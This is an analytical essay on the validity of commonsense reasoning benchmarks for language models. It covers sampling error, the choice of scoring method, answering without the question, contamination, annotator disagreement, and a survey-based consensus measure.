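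With a hundred questions per area, the 15-point gap on temporal questions is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is enough to suggest that model A is worse than model B at them. A 5-point gap would be too small to detect reliably. To measure each area as precisely as the total, the designers would need about 400 questions per area, or 1,600 altogether.

The areas are a sample too, and this causes a bigger problem. Model A's scores in the four areas have a standard deviation of 15 points. If its scores vary this much across a long list of areas, and the designers chose four of them at random, the standard error from the choice of areas alone would be 15/√4, or 7.5 points. Writing 10,000 questions for each area wouldn't reduce this error, but using nine areas would reduce it to about 5 points.

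This favours a test with a few questions on many subjects over one with many questions on a few. Santos and colleagues moved towards the first kind, which made the scores for each area less precise. If their 173 test pairs were spread evenly over the nine areas, each would have about 19. An accuracy of 80% in one area would then have a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, and probably more, because many pairs share a question. They also didn't choose the areas at random, so we can't use a formula for random sampling to estimate how far the overall score is from a score on all 48 areas.

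Similar questions provide less information than their number suggests. For a group of *m* similar questions, the effective number of independent ones is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on any two of them. Take CycIC's 639 questions about missed calls. Even if *ρ* is only 0.1, they are worth about ten independent questions as evidence of wider ability. If it is 0.5, they are worth two. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high, since a model that can add hours to a clock time can answer them all. CommonsenseQA may have a milder version of this problem because ten workers wrote most of its questions.

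### Is there a list of what everyone knows?

To take a fair sample, designers need to know what they are sampling from. Storks and colleagues call a full classification of the knowledge and reasoning behind everyday inference an unsolved problem, and existing lists differ widely. Sakaguchi and colleagues planned for two domains, Gevers and colleagues used five areas, and Gordon and Hobbs found 48. An earlier scheme for Winograd schemas had six, including "others".

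The boundaries between categories of commonsense knowledge are also unclear. Gevers and colleagues began with a label for causal knowledge but dropped it because it applied to every question. Santos and colleagues argued about whether a question on when to do something belonged under time, activities or scheduling, since the answer could be "10 a.m." or "after eating breakfast". They decided to classify questions by the type of answer, which they said was for consistency rather than a theoretical claim.

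This objection rules out any claim that a score measures the parts of common sense in exactly the right proportions. But designers can publish the list of categories they used, and evaluators can recalculate the total with other lists and weights. The disagreement about categories doesn't affect the comparison if one model leads under every reasonable choice, but if the order changes, the total shouldn't decide which model is better. Instead of relying on a theorist's list, designers could also ask the public what they take for granted, as a survey-based measure does.

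### The tilt in CommonsenseQA

Sap and colleagues observed that CommonsenseQA's questions "mostly probe knowledge related to factual and physical commonsense". They were introducing a social benchmark and so had a reason to stress the shortage of social questions, but Talmor and colleagues' analysis supports them. Only 15 of the 100 questions they examined involved social conventions, compared with 41 that involved which things appear near each other.

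The 15% figure is uncertain, since a sample of 100 gives a range of roughly 8% to 22%. The categories may also understate the social content, because a question about where someone would go to do something can count as spatial even though the answer depends on what people usually do there. The imbalance remains despite both points, because even 22% would be a small share for one of the two domains that Storks and colleagues consider fundamental.

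Reweighting would help. CommonsenseQA's test set has about 1,225 questions, of which about 184 should involve social conventions. That is enough to measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about 3 points. But someone would first have to label all the questions, and only about 37 would involve preconditions. Reweighting also can't cover subjects the workers never wrote about.

### When "general" means unspecified

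The most serious doubt is whether these tests have a defined scope. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world, and its rooms include one for carrots and one for things that make a lot of noise. They argue that if benchmarks measured general abilities, designers would choose the tasks systematically or from a theory. Instead, they find that designers seem to use whatever was easily available to them.

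Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, but the criticism fits CommonsenseQA and CycIC well. CommonsenseQA took its subjects from ConceptNet and CycIC took its subjects from Cyc, both of which already existed. Santos and colleagues make a similar complaint about CycIC. Its questions have labels such as "norms" and "theory of mind", but the labels are poorly defined, and its makers don't explain what part they played in writing the questions.

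Raji and colleagues also object that any dataset is finite and specific, but this part of their argument is weaker. An opinion poll of a thousand people is finite too, and it can represent a country because the pollsters know what population they are sampling from. General commonsense tests have no such population to draw from. Santos and colleagues offer a partial answer by starting from a published list. A critic can then name the 39 areas they left out, which nobody can do for CommonsenseQA.

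Specialised tests have a milder form of the same problem. Santos and colleagues argue that Social IQa covers many abilities without defining them clearly, and that nobody has shown ATOMIC's nine relations to be representative. Social IQa does mix questions about emotions, motives and practical preparations, so its total score, like a general test's, can hide differences in how well a model handles each. The problem is milder because Social IQa is limited to people's behaviour, whereas the name "CommonsenseQA" could cover almost any kind of commonsense.

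### A battery of specialised tests

An evaluator can give a model several specialised tests instead of one general test. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes Rainbow, a set of six existing benchmarks that includes Social IQa, PIQA and WinoGrande. Separate scores would make the difference between models A and B obvious, and each area would have hundreds or thousands of questions. Such a set can still have gaps. The survey describes Rainbow as covering social and physical reasoning, an emphasis that comes from the tests already available. One of the six, WinoGrande, is a general test.

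Scores on different tests are hard to compare, as Gevers and colleagues point out, because the tests differ in format and in their artefacts. After correction for guessing, for example, a score of 80% becomes 60% on PIQA and 70% on Social IQa. No such correction exists for the difficulty of the wrong answers, which changed BERT-large's score on CommonsenseQA by 36 points. A model may therefore score lower on a social test than on a physical one only because the social test's wrong answers are harder to rule out. This makes specialised tests more reliable for comparing models in one area than for identifying a model's weakest area. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) found little evidence that these tests measure separate abilities at all.

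A battery can also miss problems with combining different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a question needs both a physical and a temporal fact, and model A knows 95% of the physical facts and 65% of the temporal ones. If the two are independent, it should know both facts about 62% of the time. A much lower score, after allowing for guessing, would suggest that it has trouble using them together, which separate tests wouldn't reveal. Talmor and colleagues analysed a sample of CommonsenseQA questions and found that BERT-large scored only 23.8% on those whose answer had to meet several conditions, when guessing would score 20%. One such question is what to store a book in while travelling, with "suitcase" as the answer and "library of congress" as a distractor. This result comes from only about 23 questions and an old model, but it shows a type of failure that a general test can include.

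As a compromise, Gevers and colleagues prefer to keep one general test and report a score for each kind of knowledge. All the questions then have the same format, so differences between areas are easier to interpret. GPT-4o's labels for the kind of knowledge each question tests are imperfect, agreeing with human labels at a kappa of 0.64 on a sample of 100 questions. The shared format can also mislead, because a model that handles fill-in-the-blank sentences badly will score poorly in all five areas and appear to lack common sense in general.

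## Model scores, and what happens when the questions are altered

On Social IQa, BERT-large scored 64.5% in 2019, while Meta reported 52.2% for Llama 3 70B, a far larger model it released in 2024. BERT-large had trained on the benchmark's own questions, and Meta seems to have used a scoring method that lowered its model's score by more than 20 points, so the gap doesn't mean that models had got worse at social reasoning. Scores from different years are hard to compare without knowing how evaluators got each one.

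### Scores on the three tests since 2018

The early high scores came from fine-tuned models. By 2021, UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on six commonsense datasets, had reached 83% on Social IQa. Models without fine-tuning did much worse. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which scored 50.2%.

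Most of the newer scores below come from two later papers. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, compared ways of presenting the answer options. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested what happens when the question is missing. "Separately" means evaluators scored one option at a time by log-likelihood, and "together" means the model saw all the options and named one.

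| Test | Year | Model | Scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 2019 | BERT-large | Fine-tuned | 64.5% |
| | 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 83% |
| | 2021 | Gopher | Separately | 50.2% |
| | 2023 | GPT-4 | Together, 400 questions | 79.3% |
| | 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Separately | 51.2% |
| | 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Together | 72.9% |
| PIQA | 2019 | RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 77.1% |
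| | 2021 | Gopher | Separately | 80.5% |
| | 2026 | Gemma 3 12B | Not specified | 86.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | BERT-large | Fine-tuned | 55.9% |

Models made almost no progress on Social IQa between 2021 and 2024 when each answer option was scored separately. Their scores improved only when they were shown all three options together.

Recent CommonsenseQA results are scarcer. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports accuracy on 200 CommonsenseQA questions. Scores in one group of eight models ranged from 17.0%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing, to 82.0%. With so few questions, the top score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be close to the 88.9% that the majority answers of five people scored on a different sample in 2018.

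### Which tests developers still report

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe how benchmarks usually go out of use. Models start below 50%, improve, and level off at around 90–95%. Developers then blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow and colleagues think this hides real failures. They checked 200 Winograd schema questions and removed five bad ones. Several leading models of early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, still got one of the remaining questions wrong. In that question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", and the model must say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee.

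Frontier developers still report commonsense scores, but the clearest recent example is from a newer test, Global PIQA. Google reported a score of 93.4% for Gemini 3, in results that Kellogg (2025) reposted in *Bluesky Thread* that November. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 models from 13 developers, also includes Global PIQA among its benchmarks.

In 2026 the original three tests seem to be used mainly in research on smaller models and on training data. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the open Metis-1.6 models, gives PIQA scores between 77.3% and 80.0%. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) uses all three tests to study how to choose training text. The tests suit this work because small models still get many of the questions wrong, and separate scoring works even on a model that hasn't learned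 to follow instructions.

### One option at a time, or all together

Some questions are hard to answer without seeing the alternatives. In Borchmann's example, the question is which of several things has the greatest mass, and "puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one is a horse. He used GPT-4o to look for such questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, and it classified 31% of the questions in the harder part as this type.

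He gives no such count for Social IQa, but the same problem arises there. In one question, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone. The options for describing Tracy are "giving", "selfish" and "very generous". Two of these fit, so the model has to judge which fits better, and it can't do that directly if it sees only one at a time. Scoring the options separately compares how probable each phrase is, which also depends on its length and how common its words are.

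Showing the options together raised Social IQa scores by up to 24 points. The best models then came within about 5 points of the human score. Developers rarely say which method they used, so Borchmann ran both and checked which result was closer to the published one:

| Model | Published Social IQa score | Separately | Together | Method the developer probably used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | 51.2% | 72.9% | Separately |
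| Gemma 2 27B | 53.7% | 58.3% | 70.0% | Separately |
| Qwen 14B | 77.9% | 56.2% | 78.6% | Together |

In the published scores, Qwen 14B leads Llama 3 70B by almost 26 points. When both models are tested with the same method, the lead is 5 or 6 points, whichever method is used.

The choice of whether to show the answer options together can also distort comparisons between subjects. For Llama 3, Meta apparently showed them together on ARC but not on Social IQa. The published scores, 92.9% on ARC and 52.2% on Social IQa, suggest that the model is excellent at school science and poor at everyday social situations. In Borchmann's tests with the options together, the scores were 91.3% and 72.9%, a gap less than half as large.

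Borchmann recommends showing the options together on Social IQa and PIQA, but not on tests such as WinoGrande and HellaSwag, where the model completes a passage and the probability of the text is a natural measure. He acknowledges that showing the options together has drawbacks. For example, a model may favour whichever option comes first, and may more easily spot patterns in how people wrote the options.

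Another difficulty is that many weak models can't reliably name an option by its letter. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluation, therefore allows separate scoring for smaller models and joint presentation for larger ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this standard by running both and reporting the better result. This is fairer to each model, but two models in the same column may have been tested in different formats. *Global PIQA* also uses separate scoring for models without instruction training. It lets the others write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives them room to reason before a program extracts the answer. Researchers are still working out which format suits which model, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two across 22 models and eight benchmarks.

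### What survives of the claim about social intelligence

In 2022, Sap and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 lacked social intelligence, based on its 55% score on Social IQa and its poor results on false beliefs. They also doubted that making models larger would fix this. Borchmann objects that a low score doesn't show a deficit in social reasoning if the answers were scored separately and most of the gap disappears when the model is shown all the options.

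In their 2023 update, however, Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 itself did worse when it saw the options together. On 400 questions without worked examples, it scored 45% when the options were scored separately and no better than chance when they were shown together. The first version of GPT-3.5 scored 53% with separate scoring and was also at chance with the joint format. Only models that had also trained on human feedback could use the joint format, and they scored between 60% and 79.3%.

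So the original finding holds for GPT-3 only in the limited sense that neither method got good social judgements out of it. GPT-3 could still have had knowledge that neither method revealed, since a model that can't handle lettered options will fail regardless of what it knows. Li and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in Gopher. Sixty-four worked examples raised its score on Social IQa by 7.3 points but its scores on PIQA and HellaSwag by 1 point or less. They attributed the larger gain to the examples helping Gopher get used to Social IQa's unnatural wording.

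The broader claim about large models has not held up well. Even in 2022, Sap and colleagues' appendix reported a score of 73% for PaLM with no more than five examples. Li and colleagues had similarly extended the trend across six sizes of Gopher and estimated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on Social IQa. Borchmann's best models came within 5 points of human performance with hundreds of times fewer parameters. The forecast depended on training and scoring methods staying the same, but both changed.

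The objection about format is weaker against the findings on secondary characters and false beliefs, because GPT-4 still had trouble with both when it could see all the options.

### Taking the question away

Li and colleagues also tested how much of Gopher's score depended on the question by having the model score the answer options on their own. For WinoGrande, they kept only the part of the sentence from the blank onwards. Chizhov and colleagues later did much the same with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model.

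The table gives accuracy with and without the question. The "share left" is how much of the model's lead over guessing remains once the question has gone:

share left = (accuracy without question − guessing) / (full accuracy − guessing)

| Test | Guessing | Gopher, full | Gopher, no question | Share left | Gemma, full | Gemma, no question | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 80.5% | 73.2% | 76% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 74% |
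| Global PIQA, English | 50% | | | | 84.6% | 79.7% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.1% | 57.0% | 59% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 73% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 18% | | | |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 71.1% | 50.8% | 4% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 0% |

With the goals removed from PIQA and only the solutions shown, both models kept about three-quarters of their lead over random guessing. They kept even more of it on the English part of Global PIQA, but that part has only 100 questions and the drop was about five answers, so the difference from PIQA could easily be due to chance.

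WinoGrande seems to be the only test that the models couldn't answer without the question. Gopher's score on it fell from 71.1% to 50.8%. Gemma's result is weaker evidence, because Gemma scored only 58.9% with the full sentence and lost almost the same number of points on WinoGrande (9.1) as on PIQA (9.3).

Social IQa also does fairly well here, which is surprising, since BERT-large kept more than a third of its lead over guessing when it was given only the answers. The likely reason is that BERT-large was fine-tuned on thousands of the dataset's questions and could learn what right answers tend to look like, while Gopher could only rely on how likely each phrase was in general. If so, the artefacts in Social IQa matter most for fine-tuned models, while those in PIQA affect any model trained on a lot of text.

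Larger models also scored higher on PIQA when they were not shown the goal. Between the smallest Gopher model, with 44 million parameters, and the largest, the full score rose by 17.9 points and the score without the goal rose by 13.0. Most of the apparent progress in matching solutions to goals therefore came from recognising plausible solutions better.

One remedy is to score each option by how much the question raises its probability:

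*S*(*c*) = log *P*(*c* | question) − log *P*(*c*)

Suppose the right answer has a log probability of −10 on its own and −6 after the question, while the wrong one has −6 on its own and −5 after it. Ordinary scoring picks the wrong answer, because −5 is higher than −6. Subtracting each answer's log probability on its own from its log probability after the question gives 4 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so the model is marked correct.

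Li and colleagues recommend either using this method or reporting the model's score without the question alongside its full score. They also tested a version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters, whose PIQA score ranged from 62.5% with the worst combination of scoring rule and prompt to 78.7% with the best. That 16-point range is wider than the gap in scores between this model and one about 160 times smaller.

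### What answering without the question proves

If a model answers a PIQA question correctly without seeing the goal, its answer is no evidence that it can choose a method to suit a purpose. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that such results undermine construct validity, and they are right about this ability.

Choosing the right solution without seeing the goal doesn't show that a model lacks physical knowledge, because a reader can sometimes infer what a solution is for. Someone who reads only "blow into a tin can" and "blow into a bin bag" may not guess that the goal is an outdoor pillow, but will see that only the bag can inflate. A model that picks the bag for this reason is using knowledge that PIQA is meant to test, but it gets the same score as a model that picks it because "bin bag" is a more common phrase.

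Gemma scored 9 points higher on PIQA with the goal than without it, so it was using the goal on at least some questions. Its score without the goal also depends on whether other text takes the goal's place. When Chizhov and colleagues replaced the goal with "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page, Gemma's score fell to 71.4%, lower than with no goal at all. Irrelevant text evidently makes the model worse at choosing between the options.

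### The HellaSwag audit

In HellaSwag, a model picks the best ending to a short description of an everyday activity. The test shows what can go wrong when a machine writes the wrong answers. The descriptions and right endings come from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow. The first GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that other models rated as plausible. The test is still popular, and Chizhov and colleagues note that it appears in the reports for GPT-4, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3.

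Gemini 2.5 Flash checked all 10,042 validation questions for faults. It found language errors in the right ending of 24.1% of the questions and in at least one wrong ending of 68.6%, so a model can gain an advantage just by avoiding endings with bad English. Gemini also rated 8.0% of the questions as having more than one good answer.

Its most striking figure is that 85.1% of the questions have a wrong ending that makes no sense in any context, but this figure is doubtful. When two people checked 100 questions, they agreed with each other on this point only 40% of the time, and one of them agreed with Gemini only 47% of the time. The figures for language errors are more reliable, with agreement of around 70% or higher.

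Chizhov and colleagues then tested ten models without the descriptions. All ten chose the right ending on 18% of the questions, and on average 68% of the models' choices stayed the same as before. The paper infers that the description is not decisive in most questions, but the 68% is weaker support than it seems, because a model that is usually right in both conditions will usually give the same answer in both. Qwen 2.5 32B, when shown the endings together, scored 92% with the description and 70% without. Even if the two results were unrelated, it would get both right 64% of the time (0.92 × 0.70), and the actual figure was 67%. The 70% score is better evidence, since guessing would give 25%.

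Repairing a test may not change which models look best. Gevers and Daelemans ranked 23 open models on four benchmarks and on revised versions of them, using separate scoring throughout. The rankings stayed much the same on filtered versions of HellaSwag and Social IQa and on a paraphrased PIQA, and changed noticeably only on WinoWhat, a paraphrased WinoGrande. This stability doesn't show that the rankings reflect common sense.

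### Test questions in the training data

A model may also do well because its training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, traced cases to benchmarks built from web pages, quizzes that reuse benchmark questions, and papers and blogs that quote them as examples. In most of the contaminated cases it found, the answer appeared along with the question.

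Developers usually check by looking for shared sequences of words. They then compare the score on all the questions with the score on those that seem clean. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) flagged 29% of PIQA questions and found that accuracy was 3 points lower on the clean ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts a question as contaminated if enough of it consists of eight-token sequences that also occur in the training data. It gives these estimates for three sizes of model:

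| Test | Questions contaminated | Estimated gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 55% | 7.9 to 8.5 points |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.3 to 14.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.1 to 0.8 points |

The estimated gain equals the share of questions that are contaminated times the difference in accuracy between contaminated and clean questions. On PIQA, the contaminated share is 55% and the estimated gain is about 8 points, so Llama 3 did about 15 points better on the contaminated questions than on the clean ones (8/0.55).

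Some of that difference may not come from memory. A question made of common phrases is more likely to share eight tokens with a web page, and it may also be easier. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting questions in the training data themselves. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes such an experiment.

The researchers added questions from seven benchmarks, including Social IQa and PIQA, to the training data between 4 and 144 times each and held back 10,000 others. Both groups had the same mix of benchmarks, so a difference in accuracy between them is much less likely to be due to one group having harder questions.

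Estimates of contamination also depend heavily on the method and the training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) puts CommonsenseQA at 1.6% and HellaSwag at 12.4%, far below the figures for Llama 3. HellaSwag is much more contaminated than CommonsenseQA in both sets of figures, probably because it draws on WikiHow, a popular site. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found substantial contamination of both PIQA and HellaSwag in two collections of training text, and larger Llama models generally gained more from the contamination.

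Contamination probably isn't the main reason that models can answer PIQA without the goal. Gopher's developers removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test questions, yet without the goal it still kept 76% of its lead over guessing, about the same as Gemma. The role of contamination in HellaSwag is less clear. Chizhov and colleagues found that models were no better at answering without the description when a question closely resembled one in HellaSwag's training set. But only the right endings are real text from the web, so a model trained on the original WikiHow pages could recognise them without having seen HellaSwag.

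Contamination makes recent progress on PIQA hard to judge. Gemma scored 5.9 points higher in 2026 than Gopher did in 2021, which is less than the roughly 8 points that Llama 3 may have gained from contaminated questions.

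## Whether people agree on the right answers

A model's score depends partly on the gold answers, which a small group of people usually chose. For Social IQa, three workers voted on each question. If other people would have chosen differently, a model can lose marks for a sensible answer or gain them for a poor one. Event2Mind and ATOMIC partly avoid this problem by accepting several answers, but a multiple-choice question needs a single correct one. Several research groups have checked the chosen answers by asking people the questions again.

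### New ratings for Social IQa and CommonsenseQA

Palta and colleagues compared a specialised test, Social IQa, with a general one, CommonsenseQA. They took 125 questions from each and collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible the answer options were, or five per option. On each test, the option with the highest average rating differed from the gold answer for 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%).

The gold answers therefore matched people's judgements about as often on the general test as on the specialised one. But with samples this small, the true mismatch rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 30% on either test. CommonsenseQA also has four distractors per question and Social IQa only two, so the mismatch rate per distractor is about 6% on CommonsenseQA and 11% on Social IQa.

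Raters also agreed less on Social IQa than on CommonsenseQA, with scores of 0.46 and 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Social questions may be more open to interpretation. Social IQa's method may also contribute, since question switching produces distractors that are true of the situation.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the gold answer is wrong. Take the question about Tracy, who pays for a class trip, and suppose that five people rate the options from 1 to 5. These ratings are invented:

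| Option | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.4 |
| Very generous | 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 4.6 |
| Selfish | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |

If the gold answer is "giving", this question counts as a mismatch because of a single point out of 45. Both answers are rated well, so we learn little about a model from which one it picks. Palta and colleagues found that people were more likely to disagree about the best answer when the top two ratings were close. When they read the mismatched questions, they often found ambiguous wording or options that didn't fit. Language models also had low and erratic accuracy on these questions.

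Some of the mismatches probably come from rating each option separately. The top-rated option matched the gold answer only 77.6% of the time, even though averaging five ratings should cancel out many individual mistakes. Individual workers who saw all the options together matched the gold answer on 84.4% of Social IQa's test questions, and the majority of five people matched it 88.9% of the time on CommonsenseQA. Borchmann's objection to scoring models one option at a time applies to these human ratings too. The 22.4% of questions with a mismatch are better treated as questions to check than as errors.

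### Slips and real disagreements

People may disagree because some were careless or because the question has no settled answer. To measure the disagreement, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, borrowed a method from research on criminal sentencing. Some judges are harsher than others in general (level noise), and some are harsher only on certain crimes (pattern noise).

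In a benchmark, the annotators are the judges. If each label is 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", level noise is the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. To calculate pattern noise, the researchers take the standard deviation of the labels on each question, then the standard deviation of those results across questions. They applied both measures to the labels that six annotators had given, in two formats, to the nine-area benchmark based on Gordon and Hobbs's list. Level noise ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 and pattern noise from 0.22 to 0.23, so the annotators were about equally likely to answer "true" overall but disagreed about particular questions.

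However, the pattern measure is hard to interpret because it captures how unevenly disagreement is spread, not how much there is. If the annotators split evenly on every question, pattern noise would be zero.

The researchers' other dataset, ComVE, gives clearer results. It contains pairs of similar sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", one of which is more plausible than the other. Kejriwal and colleagues showed 2,000 of these sentences to crowdworkers one at a time, and five workers marked each as plausible or implausible. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, four agreed on 497, and the other 254 split three to two.

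About 10% of labels disagreed with the majority label for their sentence. If each worker had mislabelled 10% of sentences at random, about 8% of the sentences would have split three to two. The actual share was 12.7%, so some sentences do divide people. One was "a dog plays volleyball", which some workers found plausible, perhaps because they pictured a dog knocking a ball about. Removing the second sentence of each pair may have added to the disagreement, since plausibility is easier to judge by comparison.

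Kejriwal and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group. They scored it once against the workers' majority and once against ComVE's original gold answers:

| Workers' votes | Share of sentences | ChatGPT against the majority | ChatGPT against the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 62.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 24.9% | 90% | 86% |
| 3 to 2 | 12.7% | 70% | 76% |

Weighting these results by group size gives ChatGPT about 90.5% under either set of answers, because the differences cancel out. The choice of gold answers matters more for interpreting the errors. Measured against the majority answers, about 40% of ChatGPT's estimated errors fell on the eighth of the sentences where people had split three to two, and where two out of five people would also have been marked wrong.

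The researchers also warn that a lead of 3 to 5 points on a leaderboard may not show that one model is better than another. They base this partly on the margins of error around each annotator's accuracy. But those margins reflect the number of questions more than the noise in the labels, because 300 questions at 90% accuracy would give a margin of about 3 points even if nobody disputed any of the gold answers.

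### Scores without the faulty questions

Mousavi and colleagues removed the 576 development questions in Social IQa they had judged faulty. All five models they tested did better on the remaining 1,378. The last column below is calculated from the other two and is approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | All questions | Without faulty questions | Faulty questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
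| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% |

Removing the faulty questions raised the stronger models' scores most. GPT-4 gained 9 points and o1 gained 12, which put o1 slightly ahead. About 70% of o1's apparent errors had been on faulty questions, so a developer who looked only at its original score of 80% would have greatly overestimated how much social knowledge it still lacked.

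These gains may be somewhat overstated. Mousavi and colleagues looked for faults partly by checking cases where a model seemed to lose marks for valid reasoning. If they checked the questions models got wrong more closely than the rest, removing the faulty ones would raise scores more than if they hadn't seen the models' answers. They also describe o1's 92% as better than human accuracy, but the human figure of 87% covers all the questions, including the faulty ones, and people would probably also do better on the cleaned set.

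A cleaned test can still give unstable scores. The researchers asked GPT-4o to reword each remaining question five ways without changing its meaning, and every model's score varied with the wording. They take this as evidence that the models rely on surface patterns, which may be right. But some rewordings may have changed which answer is best, since even a slight change can do this when two options are close, and people checked only 15% of the new versions.

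### A survey in place of gold answers

All these checks assume that a question has a right answer, which the benchmark may have missed. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) don't assume there is a right answer. They treat common sense as what members of a community believe and know that others believe, so they measure it with a survey.

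The survey has 4,407 short statements from seven sources, including ConceptNet, ATOMIC, books of aphorisms and political campaign emails. In September 2022, 2,046 people each read 50 randomly chosen statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement got about 23 responses.

A person's consensus score is the share of statements on which their own view matches the majority's. Their awareness score is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view, whatever they think themselves. The overall score, which the researchers call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

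commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Someone who sides with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts the majority's answer on 45 has a consensus score of 0.8 and an awareness score of 0.9. Their overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. For example, scores of 1 and 0.5 give 0.71 instead of 0.75.

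Statements get scores too, but their consensus is defined differently. If *d* is the share of people who agree with a statement, its consensus is

*c* = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|

Consensus, *c*, is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Awareness, *a*, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority opinion. A statement's score is √(*c* × *a*). For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 thought that most others would, so *c* is 0.73, *a* is 0.95 and the score is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14, so its score couldn't exceed 0.38 even if everyone had predicted the majority opinion correctly.

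### Twenty-five of 35 models below the median

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions and scored each model as if it were another respondent. They compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. Twenty-five models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o beat only about a third.

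Most of the models are old. They come from families such as Flan-T5, Falcon, Llama 2 and 3, Gemma, Qwen2, Mistral, Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Apart from GPT-5, released in August 2025, the models named below and in most of these families date from between late 2022 and mid-2024:

| Model | Released | Score on all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 82.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 81.1% |
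| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | April 2024 | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 80.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | 61.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 46.5% |

The count of 25 therefore applies mostly to models that developers have since replaced. Newer models won't necessarily do better, because scores on this measure didn't closely follow general ability. Within a family, a model ten times larger scored 8.6 points higher on average. But among the 24 models with ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies, ratings were not significantly linked to survey scores. Flan-T5-XXL, an early and fairly small model, almost tied with GPT-4.

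The human comparison is also less precise than a percentile suggests. With only 50 statements, a score of around 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so chance often determines whether a model outscores a person. This pulls the share of people a model outscores towards 50%. A model that is slightly better than almost everyone would still score below many people. Chance also raises the percentiles of weaker models, so their true rank is probably lower.

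### When the majority is wrong

The obvious objection to this measure is that the majority can be wrong. If most people in the survey believed that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones, a model that answered correctly would lose marks for consensus.

How much this matters depends on the statement. The majority can be wrong about how objects fall, but it can hardly be wrong about whether people expect a guest to bring a gift, because that depends on what people think. It also matters less for the awareness part of the score, which tests whether a model knows what people take for granted. This is close to the usual meaning of commonsense knowledge, and a model can do well on it without sharing any popular mistakes. The consensus part rewards agreement with the majority, so a model that predicted the majority perfectly but rejected a fifth of its beliefs, all for good reasons, would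 score only 89% overall.

Reporting awareness separately would answer much of the objection. It probably wouldn't change these models' results much, since their consensus and awareness scores were mostly about equal. On average, a model answered the two questions differently only about 10% of the time.

The choice of statements is a bigger problem. About 38% came from campaign emails, aphorisms and news reports, and raters classed nearly two-thirds of all the statements as opinions. One reads "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats." Whether someone disagrees with that depends much more on their politics than on their common sense. The individual score also gives every statement equal weight, so a model loses as much for disagreeing with 12 out of 21 people as with all 21.

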